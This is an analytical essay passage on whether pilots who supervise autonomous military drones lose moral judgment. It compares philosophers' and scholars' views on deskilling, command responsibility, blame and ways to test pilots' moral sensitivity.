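Pilots override drones less often as the software improves. A pilot who makes 150 flights a year with drones and has to override one on one flight in 30 practises overriding five times a year. If better software cuts the rate to one flight in 600, the pilot practises once every four years, and the remaining cases are probably the hardest, as they were for the Patriot crews of 2003.

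Approving strikes frequently doesn't build skill by itself. According to Vallor, people learn from their mistakes and from correction. A pilot who approves 500 targets and is never told which were wrong has not practised judgment. The French aircrew who improved at a simpler, spatial check got feedback after every attempt.

Many fighter pilots finish a career without ever firing at another aircraft, so drones can't take away much real practice at killing. But they might take away training in which a pilot argues over a decision with a human wingman and hears afterwards what the wingman saw.

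### Does good character carry over?

The Norwegian philosopher Sigurd Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, accepts that deskilling is a danger but thinks Vallor misplaces it. He says her argument depends on military virtue being a special kind of virtue that people can acquire only in war. If military courage is ordinary courage in a new setting, a decent person already has most of what the job requires and needs to learn how the setting works rather than develop a new character.

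Hovd gives two reasons to reject the idea of a special military virtue. Most soldiers see too little combat to form moral habits from it. The idea would also undermine civilian control of the military, because elected politicians without combat experience would have no standard for judging it.

Hovd illustrates his view with Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot in Vietnam whom Vallor also admires. On 16 March 1968, US soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the hamlets of My Lai and My Khe. Thompson landed his helicopter between fleeing villagers and the advancing troops. Hovd traces Thompson's courage partly to his upbringing in Georgia, in a family that denounced racism and valued discipline, and to his time in the Boy Scouts and in church.

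One biography is weak evidence, and many of the soldiers who did the killing had presumably also grown up with churches and families that disapproved of murder. Vallor's argument could also hold without a special military virtue. Kindness is not specific to medicine, but a kind doctor still needs practice at giving patients bad news, and a kind pilot may need practice at deciding whether the expected harm to a village is too great to justify destroying a missile launcher.

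Thompson also flew over the hamlets and realised what was happening. Hovd's reply to Vallor depends on the supervisor being similarly aware, but a pilot looking at icons may never see the detail that would have stopped a decent person. If Hovd is right, the design of the display affects moral judgment at least as much as the pilot's combat experience does.

### When the institution loses the skill

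Hovd's own account starts from the idea that skills depend on their surroundings. In 1951 the American professional basketball league widened the lane in front of the basket from 6 feet to 12, which made very tall players less effective even though their abilities had not changed. Similarly, a new weapon can change what good judgment requires while the soldiers stay the same.

Hovd's military example is the American drone strike campaign. Drones made each strike cheaper and removed the risk to a pilot, so the government could strike more often. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued that nothing about the technology itself made it unlawful. Hovd replies that this overlooks scale, including what it is like for civilians to live under constantly circling armed aircraft. An operator who judges one strike at a time may never see that effect. Hovd therefore expects deskilling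 to appear mainly among leaders, who are responsible for the whole campaign.

Every pilot managing drones could judge each patrol well while the air force sent drones, and used force, in places where it would never have risked a crew. Hovd does not measure leaders' judgment before and after drones arrived. A government that strikes more often because drones reduce the risk to its crews may understand the consequences and accept them, which would be a fault of values rather than a loss of skill.

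The law scholar Gökhan Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, defends Vallor and goes further. He draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. In Kelman's account, authority makes people feel they have no choice, routine removes occasions to choose, and dehumanisation makes the victims matter less. Güneysu thinks that software with a long record of success could acquire that kind of authority over the soldiers who supervise it.

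Güneysu also answers critics who doubt that deskilling will happen. The theologian Nigel Biggar expects soldiers who work with artificial intelligence to be "differently skilled", and Güneysu replies that the new skills may be lesser ones. Guha and Galliott call Vallor's expectation of deskilling speculative. Güneysu answers that researchers have documented deskilling in civilian work such as nursing, which is a fair reason to suspect it in armies too. But a nurse who loses technical tasks to a monitor has not necessarily become worse at moral judgment, so the civilian evidence supports only part of his claim.

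His most serious claim is that early signs of moral deskilling have appeared among Israeli troops in Gaza. He quotes the journalist Yuval Abraham, whose sources described a targeting system called Lavender. One source said people typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, discuss the same systems but decline to draw conclusions about deskilling. They add that accusations often fail to distinguish software that advises from people who decide.

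Even if Abraham's report is accurate, it is poor evidence for Vallor's mechanism. It covers the early stages of the war, too soon for officers to have lost a skill through years without practice. Abraham also reports that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the software's lists without requiring them to check the lists thoroughly. Those officers may still have known how to judge a target when their superiors stopped asking them to. This would fit Hovd's account better, although officers who worked that way for years could eventually lose the skill. Güneysu himself lists other causes, including the imbalance of power and the army's rules of engagement, and says that further research must establish how much artificial intelligence contributed.

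### Mercy through a screen

Andrew Rebera of the Royal Military Academy in Brussels and Nathan Wood of the Hamburg University of Technology argue in *Virtues and Rules in War* (2025) that the traditional virtues of soldiers survive remote warfare. They are responding to philosophers such as Robert Sparrow, who thinks courage and mercy have little place in the work of people who kill from safety while watching through a camera.

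Their main example is the surrender of Ruslan Anitin, a Russian conscript, in Ukraine in 2023. Ukrainian drones were hunting him through his trenches when he came out, raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated to attack. Officers of their brigade conferred briefly and ordered them to take him prisoner, and a drone guided him to Ukrainian lines. One pilot said afterwards that he had felt sorry for Anitin, even though he was an enemy.

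The story shows that a person can feel compassion for someone seen only on a screen, which Sparrow had doubted. It shows much less about mission managers, because these pilots were watching one man and had time to hesitate, and their officers made the decision. A pilot directing several drones might see Anitin as one of six icons, or not see him at all if software did the searching. The pilots were also practising the judgment that Vallor fears automation will remove, so their mercy is compatible with her argument.

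Rebera and Wood argue that soldiers often fear letting their comrades down more than they fear death, and that overcoming this fear takes moral courage. A mission manager would need that courage to refuse a target while colleagues on the radio were pressing for an attack.

Rebera and Wood also argue that soldiers who are out of danger have more time and less stress, so armed forces should expect better decisions from them. These soldiers need practical wisdom, the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation and weigh it well, and they need to know when to doubt a machine and when to doubt themselves. The argument applies to an operator on the ground or in a radar aircraft, but a fighter pilot who directs drones in combat is in danger and has little time. If Rebera and Wood are right, moving control of the drones out of the fighter could improve moral judgment as well as reduce workload.

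One objection to governing remote soldiers mainly by rules is that someone always has to interpret a rule. Drones make this objection stronger, because software applies a limit as written, even in cases its author never imagined.

### The comparison with command

Jonathan Alexander's *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025) compares a person who deploys autonomous weapons to the commander of a Marine company. Marines in the field are in effect autonomous, because their commander can't control each shot. But the commander still feels responsible for what they do and may be legally accountable for it. Officers have led this way for centuries without obviously losing their moral judgment. If a mission manager is a kind of commander, acting through others should not by itself erode moral judgment.

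Alexander also cites the defence writer Christian Brose, who thinks machines will do technical work and leave people more time for ethical questions. This is possible if someone protects that time, but the Army aviators who handed tasks to software did not find the work easier.

Like a commander, a mission manager sets limits, accepts risks and answers for results. The two jobs are much less alike in how their subordinates behave.

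Human subordinates can question or refuse an order. A lieutenant told to attack a farmhouse can say that there were children in the yard an hour ago. A drone can report what its sensors detect and request confirmation when its instructions require it, but it won't raise a concern that nobody designed it to recognise. Hovd draws on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that commanding and obeying each call for their own practical wisdom, so a soldier who obeys well has considered whether the order serves the common good. An order to a drone therefore depends on one person's judgment and the software's limits, without the second person's judgment that a human wingman would provide.

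Thompson was not in command of the troops at My Lai, but he intervened to stop the killing. A force of drones would have no one in his position unless another person was watching.

A soldier who carries out an obviously criminal order is guilty along with the officer who gave it, so the soldier has a personal reason to object. Nobody can punish a drone, so responsibility stays with the people who directed, designed or approved it.

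Officers also usually reach command after doing some of the work they direct. The Air Force's first mission managers have the same advantage, since they are experienced pilots. Their successors might direct drones from their first year in a squadron without ever having led a human wingman through a difficult decision. If Vallor is right, the early years will make the new role look safer than it is, because those pilots will be using judgment they gained in the old one.

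Command may not be a safe model anyway if commanders are starting to rely on software too. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, worry that decision aids will erode the practical wisdom of commanders and their staffs. Vallor worries that people will stop practising judgment. Ringquist and Thompson also worry that commanders will get into the habit of deferring, because each recommendation they accept without thinking strengthens that habit. This could happen even if the recommendations were better than the commanders' own decisions.

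Ringquist and Thompson propose training officers both with and without the software, and teaching them not to rely on it too much. A squadron could do the same by having pilots judge some targets before they see the drone's recommendation. Ringquist and Thompson reason from Aristotle and offer no evidence of how quickly deferring to the software becomes a habit, or whether occasional practice without it would break that habit.

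### Blame without control

Ringquist and Thompson insist that responsibility remains with the commander, who must therefore make the decision. This is sound as a rule for assigning duties, but it can be unfair if the commander had no real way to prevent the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this problem a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, she argues, the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

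The Patriot tactical director whom an Army board recommended for a reprimand after the F/A-18 shootdown came close to this. A mission manager could be even more exposed, because after a wrong strike the records would contain a pilot's name and the time of the approval, but might omit a late picture, a misleading display or a software update from the week before.

The law of command is fairer than this. Under international law, commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or had reason to know about them and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish them. Under an equivalent test for a mission manager, investigators would consider what the display showed, how many seconds the pilot had, who set the drone's limits, and whether refusing was practical. If the pilot had no real opportunity to catch the mistake, they should look to the people who designed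 the system or approved it for use. Ringquist and Thompson allow for this by saying that designers of artificial intelligence also bear responsibility for what it does.

Misplaced blame could damage judgment as well as careers. People learn from an outcome when they can connect it to something they decided. Pilots who see a colleague punished for an error that nobody could have caught may learn to protect themselves, either by refusing anything doubtful or by following the software so that they can say they did. The organisation also learns nothing, and the design fault remains.

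Alexander's discussion of moral luck, cases in which people's moral standing seems to depend on things outside their control, helps separate guilt from blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would think something was wrong with the driver if he felt no regret, but would also think it wrong to condemn him. A pilot whose drone kills the wrong person may be in the same position, and an air force can treat the pilot's regret as a sign of conscience without taking it as an admission of fault.

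### What each side predicts

The positions lead to different predictions about the people who do the job, and evidence could count against each of them.

| Source | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vallor | Pilots who have only ever managed machines judge attacks worse than those who once made the decisions themselves | Both groups judge equally well after years in the role |
| Hovd | Pilots judge about as well as before, while leaders miss the effects of operating on a larger scale | Pilots get worse even where leaders review the overall effects closely |
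| Rebera and Wood | Operators with time and safety judge better than soldiers in danger | Operators in safe posts approve bad targets just as readily |
| Güneysu | Respect for the rules of war weakens across a force as it relies more on autonomy | Units that use more autonomy break the rules no more often, in similar fighting |
| Ringquist and Thompson | People who regularly accept a machine's advice judge worse without it | Long-term users do as well without the advice as people who never had it |
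| Alexander | Operators feel responsible for what their machines do, and some suffer for it | Operators feel little responsibility, even years later |

None of the six sources includes a measurement of operators' moral judgment. The closest data are on distress. Alexander cites a study by Otto and Webber that found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between US pilots of remotely piloted and crewed aircraft, and other studies that found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. These results are evidence against the idea that distance makes killing feel like a game. They don't show whether the crews judged targets well, because a person can feel terrible about a decision and make the same mistake again. Those crews also flew their aircraft and chose when to fire, so their experience may differ from that of people who supervise autonomous machines. According to Alexander,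 there is little research on how autonomous weapons affect their users morally and psychologically.

The *TWCF Project Description* from Humanising Machine Intelligence, at the Australian National University, proposes combining philosophy, social psychology and computer science to study whether automating moral decisions reduces people's moral skill, and how to prevent it.

A test of moral skill could check whether pilots respond to facts that matter, which would not require an agreed right answer for each attack. Researchers could show a pilot two versions of the same proposed strike, hours apart and mixed in with others, with two civilians nearby in one version and twenty in the other. Some pilots would approve both for good reasons, if the target were important enough. But if a pilot's answers over many pairs hardly ever changed with the number of civilians, the value of the target or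 the chance to wait, that pilot would not be weighing those facts.

Repeating the test each year would show whether that sensitivity declined as pilots spent longer managing drones. The researchers would need to compare these pilots with others of similar age who flew without drones, since combat experience or fatigue may also change people. They would also need to test the officers who set the limits and decide how many patrols to fly, because a study of pilots alone could not detect the decline that Hovd expects.
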